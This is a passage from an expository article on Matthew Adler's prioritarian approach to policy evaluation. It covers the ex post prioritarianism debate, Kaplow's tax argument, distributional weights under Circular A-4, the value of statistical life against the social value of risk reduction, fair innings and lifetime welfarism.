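The treatment for the slight impairment gives Anandi the higher expected well-being, so a doctor who thought only of her good would choose it. An ex post prioritarian would choose the other treatment, even though nobody else would gain from it.

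Otsuka and Voorhoeve then compared Anandi with two people, Bernard and Chimwala. Bernard will certainly have the severe impairment, and treatment would raise him from 2 to 4. Chimwala will certainly have the slight one, and treatment would raise her from 7 to 10. It is plausible to treat Bernard, because he is worse off and has a claim against Chimwala. Anandi has no claim against herself, yet the ex post prioritarian makes the same calculation in both cases. They object that this calculation ignores the difference between one person's possible futures and two people's lives.

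Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, replied that the rule is for resolving conflicts between people. Anandi's case contains no conflict, so the doctor should give her the treatment with the higher expected well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that prioritarians can explain why Bernard comes first. He would receive his benefit at a lower level of well-being, which gives him the stronger claim. The entry also mentions Holtug's bolder reply that helping someone is more urgent in a future where that person is badly off, even if nobody else is involved.

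The 2019 reply gets Anandi's case right, but it makes the boundary between the two kinds of case matter too much. Suppose that the treatment for the severe impairment would also spare a stranger a mild headache. That creates a conflict, so g applies, and the doctor has to switch to a treatment that gives Anandi half a unit less expected well-being. Holtug's bolder reply avoids this, but only by accepting the verdict that Otsuka and Voorhoeve found implausible. The objection shows that giving priority to the worse off is harder to defend under uncertainty than when outcomes are known, though it doesn't show that utilitarianism is right. Voorhoeve still admired Adler's work, and in a review of the 2012 book he called Adler "a grandmaster of the moral evaluation of public policy".

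### Marc Fleurbaey and the Oxford Handbook

Marc Fleurbaey, the economist Adler had met through the Pennsylvania conference, had proposed a different rule for uncertainty. For each possible outcome, it finds the level of well-being that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. With the square root, 80 for Carlie and 20 for Dave is as good as 45 for each. When only one person exists, that level is the person's own, so the rule gives Anandi the treatment that is better for her. But it can make a choice depend on people the choice cannot affect, which Adler's ex post rule never does.

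Adler and Fleurbaey edited *The Oxford Handbook of Well-Being and Public Policy* (2016). It covers the methods governments use to evaluate policy, theories of well-being, ways of measuring and comparing it, and objections to basing policy on it. Adler's own chapter was on extended preferences. Fleurbaey brought expertise in welfare economics, and Adler brought moral philosophy and a lawyer's knowledge of how governments use CBA. Adler told Abrahamson and Jitendranath that each partner in a collaboration should bring something the other lacks, as he and Fleurbaey seem to have done.

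### Kaplow and the tax system

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, agrees with Adler that a social welfare function is the right foundation for policy. But Kaplow would use it directly only to design taxes and benefits, and would have other agencies keep using cost-benefit analysis. Adler calls this probably the best defence of cost-benefit analysis, better than the proxy argument that he and Posner had made.

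To illustrate Kaplow's case, suppose a clean-up would cost each high earner $100 and give each low earner a benefit worth $60, and there are equal numbers of both. It fails a cost-benefit test, but an SWF might rank it as an improvement because low earners gain. Now suppose the government drops the clean-up, raises each high earner's tax by $80 and gives the money to the low earners. Everyone is $20 better off than with the clean-up.

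The clean-up and the tax each narrow the gap between high and low earners by $160, so they weaken the incentive to earn more by the same amount. The usual worry about taxing high earners, that people will work less, therefore applies equally to the clean-up. A government that wants to help the poor can do so more cheaply through taxes. *Redistributing Optimally* calls it a safe bet that most legal economists would leave all redistribution of income to taxes and benefits.

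Adler told his interviewers that he found Kaplow's argument "not fully persuasive for various reasons", but he didn't give them in the interview. His other work suggests two. First, the legislature may never pass the tax change, in which case the agency has rejected the clean-up for the sake of a payment that low earners don't receive. That looks a lot like the hypothetical compensation that Adler objects to in the Kaldor-Hicks test. Second, income is only part of well-being. Adler also cares about people who are in poor health, have short lives or live in polluted places, and it is hard to target them through an income tax. Sanchirico had made a related point against Kaplow and his co-author Steven Shavell, arguing that their case is weaker when legal rules affect people differently in ways that income doesn't capture.

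These replies show that agencies should sometimes consider distribution rather than leave it to the tax system, but not that they always should. Much depends on the political question of whether legislatures adjust taxes when regulations hurt the poor. In the draft of his 2012 book, Adler left the matter for the final chapter, among the problems he would treat only tentatively. Hemel (2025), a law professor at New York University, argues that both sides should count the costs and benefits of redistribution together or leave both out. By that standard, an agency that gives extra weight to the poor should also count any effect on how much people work.

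### Distributional weights and Circular A-4

An agency can move towards an SWF without giving up CBA. It still measures gains and losses in dollars, but multiplies them by distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. Adler (2016) recommends this in *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* as a practical way to apply an SWF.

The weights depend on which SWF the agency wants to match. If one person has an income of $200,000, another has $20,000, and well-being equals the logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds ten times as much to the poorer person's well-being. A utilitarian therefore gives that person's dollars ten times the weight. A prioritarian gives them even more, because the poorer person is also worse off. With the square root as g, and the zero of well-being set at an income of $1,000, the poorer person's dollars get about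 thirteen times the weight. Most of the difference from ordinary CBA therefore comes from money being worth more to the poor.

Weights can become very large at the bottom of the income scale. Equitable Growth (2025), a report from a Washington research organisation, warns that gains and losses to most of the population could then seem almost irrelevant, which might discredit the method. It proposes a maximum weight of 5 and a minimum of 0.2, so that no dollar could count more than twenty-five times as much as another. Adler would presumably see these limits as a political compromise, since the prioritarian formula does not require them.

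The World Bank used distributional weights for a time, and British government guidance recommends them, but American agencies have rarely if ever used them. The main American guidance is Circular A-4, in which the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to analyse regulations. The 2003 version didn't discuss weights. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced it with a version that allowed agencies to use them. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the Office to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 one.

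Adler thinks elected officials should make this kind of choice. An unelected civil servant who applied their preferred SWF might be ethically right but would be overstepping their legal role, whereas a president or legislator has the democratic authority to choose one. On that view, Biden was entitled to allow the weights and Trump to withdraw them, though Adler's theory gives a reason to think only Biden's decision was good.

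## Putting the approach to use: the network with Ole Norheim and the work on risk of death

Before elected officials could adopt a prioritarian SWF, somebody had to work out what it would imply for ordinary policies. Adler founded a research network with Ole Norheim to do this. Norheim is a physician, a professor of medical ethics at the University of Bergen and an adjunct professor of global health at Harvard. He mainly studies priority setting, which means deciding which patients and treatments come first when a health service can't pay for everything.

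They called the network Prioritarianism in Practice. It aimed to develop prioritarianism into a "full-blown policy assessment tool", according to Duke Law School's *2018 Prioritarianism in Practice Conference*. Members met at Duke in October 2017 and September 2018 and in Bergen in May 2019. Specialists led a separate project on each field. The main result was the 2022 volume that Adler and Norheim edited. It covers taxation, health policy, risk regulation, education, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic, and compares prioritarianism with gross domestic product as a measure of a country's progress. Adler wrote the chapter on theory and, with the Antwerp economist Koen Decancq, the chapter on measuring well-being.

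Adler's own work has gone furthest on regulation that reduces people's risk of death, such as rules on air pollution, car design and workplace chemicals. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Adler (2025) notes that the White House budget office has routinely found that the largest benefits of major federal regulations come from lower risks of death. He began writing about the subject in law review articles in the 2000s, but most of the economics comes from his work with James Hammitt of Harvard and Nicolas Treich of the Toulouse School of Economics, which began with a joint article in 2014. Maddalena Ferranna, an economist now at the University of Southern California, joined them later.

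### The price of a small risk

Suppose someone would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Dividing the payment by the change in risk gives $10 million, which economists call this person's value of a statistical life (VSL). The name is misleading, because VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, not the amount someone would accept to die. If 100,000 people like this each paid $100, they would spend $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die.

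A poorer person might pay only $20 for the same reduction, which gives a VSL of $2 million. An analyst who uses each person's own VSL will therefore count the richer person's safety five times as much. But the poorer person may want to live just as much and have more urgent uses for the money.

Adler and his co-authors replace VSL with the social value of risk reduction (SVRR), the rate at which social welfare rises when one person's risk of death falls slightly. The utilitarian SVRR is the lifetime well-being the person can expect if they survive the year, minus their lifetime well-being if they die now. To find the prioritarian SVRR, an analyst applies the function g to each possible lifetime total before doing the same calculation.

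If well-being is measured by people's own preferences, a person's VSL equals their utilitarian SVRR divided by the well-being they would get from an extra dollar. So if two people would gain equally from survival, but an extra dollar would add a fifth as much to one person's well-being as to the other's, the first person's VSL is five times as high.

*Prioritarianism and Fatality Risk Regulation*, a chapter in the 2022 volume, compares how VSL and SVRR change with a person's wealth and existing risk of death. VSL rises with wealth, while SVRR is far less sensitive to income and can fall as income rises if the SWF gives enough priority to the worse off. VSL also rises with the risk a person already faces. Suppose two people are alike except that one has a 50% chance of dying this year and the other almost none. If money is worthless to people once they are dead, the person in danger has half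 as much reason to hold on to it and would pay about twice as much for the same small reduction in risk. Their utilitarian SVRRs are the same, since each would gain the same future by surviving.

### Age and fair innings

SVRR depends heavily on age. Suppose that each year of life is worth one unit of well-being, and that anyone who survives this year will live to 80. The table compares saving a 25-year-old with saving a 70-year-old, using the square root as the prioritarian's g:

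| | Gain in lifetime well-being | Gain in its square root |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the 25-year-old | 80 − 25 = 55 | 8.94 − 5.00 = 3.94 |
| Saving the 70-year-old | 80 − 70 = 10 | 8.94 − 8.37 = 0.58 |
| Ratio | 5.5 | about 6.8 |

The utilitarian favours the 25-year-old only because they have more years to gain, while the prioritarian also does so because someone who dies at 25 has had much less of a life than someone who dies at 70.

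People in public health use "fair innings" for a similar idea, that the young have a stronger claim to extra years because the old have already had their turn. Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings*, showed that prioritarianism gives this idea a basis in economic theory. If two people have the same income and risk at each age, a prioritarian gives the younger one more weight, relative to the older, than a utilitarian does. A utilitarian needn't favour the young at all, because the older person has more to gain if they would probably live for another decade while the younger one would probably die next year anyway.

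Fair innings can be tested separately from the number of years at stake only if both patients would gain the same number of years. Healthcare Economist's *An empirical test for the Fair Innings hypothesis* describes a single pill that would add ten years to the life of a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old, while the patient who doesn't get it dies at once. On the assumptions in the table, a utilitarian has no preference. For a prioritarian using the square root, the younger patient's ten years count about 1.7 times as much, and that patient should get the pill as long as it would add at least about five and a half years.

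Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2025), in *Fair innings*, used an online survey to ask members of the public living in France to make choices of this kind. When both patients would gain equally, about half the respondents chose the younger, a third were indifferent and a fifth chose the older. When the researchers reduced only the younger patient's gain, fewer people chose the younger patient and more chose the older.

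This is moderate support for fair innings. The people who were indifferent gave the utilitarian answer, though some may just have thought that patients deserve equal treatment. Neither theory explains why a fifth chose the older patient. A respondent could also favour the young for reasons unrelated to prioritarianism, such as imagining that a younger patient has small children. The survey can help a government judge whether the public would accept the policy, but it can't settle whether the policy is fair.

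### Judging whole lives

The age example assumes that a prioritarian should compare people's whole lives. Adler defends this assumption in the 2025 book, which Oxford University Press published open access. Under what he calls lifetime welfarism, two possible histories of the world are equally good if everyone has the same lifetime well-being in both, however each person's good and bad years are arranged.

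The alternative is to compare how people are doing at each moment or stage of life. Suppose two patients are in equal pain and there is only one dose of painkiller. One has had eighty good years and the other has had a hard life. A prioritarian who looked only at the present would have no preference, while a lifetime prioritarian would give the dose to the second patient. Many people would find the lifetime prioritarian's choice harsh, and Adler accepts that looking only at the present has some intuitive support.

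Adler has two main arguments against judging people moment by moment. On many theories of well-being, it makes no sense to ask how well off someone is at an instant, since much of what makes a life good, such as a friendship or a career, is spread over years. He also thinks that fairness concerns how people's whole lives compare, so a bad year in a good life doesn't make someone badly off in the sense relevant to fairness. Dividing lives into longer stages would help with the first problem, but Adler sees no way to decide where childhood or middle age ends that isn't arbitrary.

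On this view, death has no special moral status. An early death is bad because it lowers the lifetime well-being of the person who dies, and perhaps of others. It counts as much as any other event that lowered their well-being by the same amounts. A longer life is not always better. Adler imagines Zia, who has a terminal illness that may become unbearable. If her prospects are bad enough, her SVRR is negative. He thinks analysts should allow for this when they study laws on assisted suicide, but seldom when they study pollution or car safety. He also warns that a person's wish to die is weak evidence that they would be better off dead.

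For most of the book, Adler considers only a fixed, finite population of what he calls ordinary human persons, who develop the usual mental capacities of a person after birth and keep them, without a break in psychological continuity, until they die. This leaves out children who die in infancy, people with severe Alzheimer's disease and anyone whose existence depends on the policy. The restriction makes the theory manageable, but it leaves a gap in a book about risk, since dirty water and infectious disease kill many infants. Adler discusses all three groups in the last chapter without claiming to have definitive answers. He leaves out animals altogether, which he calls "a major incompleteness".

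### The case against cost-benefit analysis

To compare his approach with CBA, Adler built a model from American data. It has 25 groups of people, one for each combination of five ages from 20 to 60 and five income levels. Well-being in each year depends on the logarithm of income. The table gives the value of the same small reduction in risk for four of the groups, with the poorest 60-year-olds set at 1. The "moderate" prioritarian uses the logarithm of lifetime well-being as g, and the "strong" one uses a function that bends more sharply.

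| | VSL | Utilitarian SVRR | Moderate prioritarian SVRR | Strong prioritarian SVRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, poorest | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Age 20, richest | 10.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Age 60, poorest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Age 60, richest | 12.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

From the poorest group to the richest, VSL rises about elevenfold, while the utilitarian SVRR only doubles. The two measures also differ by age. The utilitarian SVRR is 2.8 times as high for a poor 20-year-old as for a poor 60-year-old, but the 20-year-old's VSL is slightly lower. The 20-year-old's income this year is about $8,300 and the 60-year-old's is about $24,900, so a dollar matters about three times as much to the 20-year-old. In the VSL, this more than offsets the extra years of life at stake.

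American agencies apply one average VSL, currently around $10 million, to everybody instead of using a different figure for each person. Adler thinks they do this in large part because people dislike the idea of valuing the rich more highly, and he cites surveys that found no public support for doing so. His most dramatic figures therefore count against the textbook version of CBA, and he needs a different argument against what agencies do.

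He provides one by asking how much each method would let a policy cost. Each policy in the next table lowers the risk of death by an average of 1 in 100,000, and everyone pays the same amount towards it. The figures are the highest cost per person at which each method would still approve:

| Who gets most of the reduction | Textbook CBA | CBA with an average VSL | Utilitarian | Moderate prioritarian | Strong prioritarian |
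|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | $96 | $96 | $50 | $65 | $94 |
| The youngest | $55 | $96 | $72 | $118 | $223 |
| The oldest | $64 | $96 | $27 | $24 | $20 |
| The poorest | $23 | $96 | $36 | $63 | $118 |
| The richest | $270 | $96 | $68 | $66 | $67 |

With an average value of a statistical life (VSL), an agency would spend as much to protect the oldest group as the youngest, even though the young have far more to lose. According to a February 2026 article from Duke Law School, Adler argues that cost-benefit analysis can misvalue risk reductions for the poor and the elderly. In this model, it mostly overvalues them for the elderly.

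Neither kind of CBA takes account of who pays. If people paid in proportion to their incomes, the utilitarian would accept an average cost of $73 for the policy that protects everyone equally, instead of $50, and the moderate prioritarian would accept $105 instead of $65. Both CBA figures would stay at $96. This insensitivity to who pays is Adler's strongest point against existing practice, because using an average VSL does not fix it.

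An agency could account for age more simply by putting a price on each expected year of life. This would give $145 for protecting the youngest and $56 for the oldest, closer to the moderate prioritarian's values. But this method also ignores who pays, and Adler argues that it has no basis in well-being because it treats a year as equally valuable to everyone, whatever their health or income.

The book also answers Kaplow's argument that governments should redistribute through taxes. Suppose the policy that protects everyone equally costs each person $70. It passes textbook CBA, but the protection is worth only about $14 to the poorest 20-year-olds, so they lose $56 each, while the richest 40-year-olds gain $301 each. A utilitarian rejects the policy, yet the government could make everyone better off by adopting it and moving some income from the winners to the losers.

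Adler replies that a utilitarian would approve of that package too. If the legislature will make the transfer, the analyst should evaluate the policy and the transfer together. If it won't, the policy does more harm than good but still passes CBA. CBA can still be useful for spotting packages that might help everyone. This is a good answer, but it works better for utilitarians than for Adler, because his ex post rule can reject a package that improves everyone's prospects.

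### A family of views

Lifetime welfarism covers several methods, which makes it hard to say that it is better than CBA. They include utilitarianism, prioritarianism of any strength, and views that favour equality or give priority to people below some threshold. Adler also doesn't choose between theories of well-being, so a government that accepted lifetime welfarism would still not know how much to spend on clean air.

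In the last table, when a policy lowers everyone's risk equally, the strong prioritarian would spend up to $94 a person, almost the same as CBA, while the utilitarian would spend at most $50. On that policy, strong prioritarianism is much closer to CBA than to utilitarianism, though both are versions of lifetime welfarism.

But Adler's comparison is narrower than the objection implies. He compares CBA with only two rules, utilitarianism and ex post prioritarianism. Both differ from CBA in the same way on several points, including by taking into account who pays. The near match between $94 and $96 also disappears when the benefits go mainly to the old or the poor. So the objection doesn't rescue CBA, but it does show how much a government would have to decide before using the alternative, starting with how much priority to give the worse off.

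No government had used a social welfare function directly when Adler was writing the book. Some have used distributional weights, but Adler says these can make cost-benefit analysis approximate only utilitarianism. No set of weights will reproduce his ex post prioritarian rule, so a government that wanted to use that rule would have to give up cost-benefit analysis.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

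Adler has kept working on choices under uncertainty. His 2025 article in *Theoretical Economics*, written with Walter Bossert, Susumu Cato and Kohei Kamaga, deals with ex post versions of prioritarianism and of sufficientarianism, the view that bringing people up to an adequate level of well-being matters most. In talks at McGill University in September 2025 and at a workshop that December, he asked whether someone who cares about fair distribution must also hold that people unaffected by a policy are irrelevant to judging it. His argument for prioritarianism over egalitarianism relies on this principle, so a negative answer would be a problem for that argument.

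Adler has also worked on policies that change who will exist. In 2025 he published a reconsideration of "narrowly person-affecting" ethics in *Economics and Philosophy*. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Duke Law School lists a January 2024 talk in which he summed up the narrow version as "Paretian, Equity-Regarding, Desert-Neutral, Repugnant". It favours whatever helps someone and hurts nobody, gives weight to fair distribution and ignores what people deserve. "Repugnant" refers to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Many philosophers think a theory that implies this must be wrong.

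Adler has also begun to address a gap in his 2025 book, which contains no method for weighing animals' suffering against changes in people's lives. An analyst who applied the book to a pesticide would count the people it poisoned and leave out the animals. Adler took up the problem in a talk called "Lifetime Prioritarianism, Dual Aggregation, and Animal Well-Being", which he gave three times between June and November 2025. He thinks no plausible theory could ignore a cow's severe pain. But he argues for judging people's lives as wholes partly because people are aware of themselves as existing over time, and many animals that can suffer have no such awareness. For them the right unit may be the moment or the stage, in which case an analyst has to weigh a cow's afternoon of pain against a change in the whole of someone's life.
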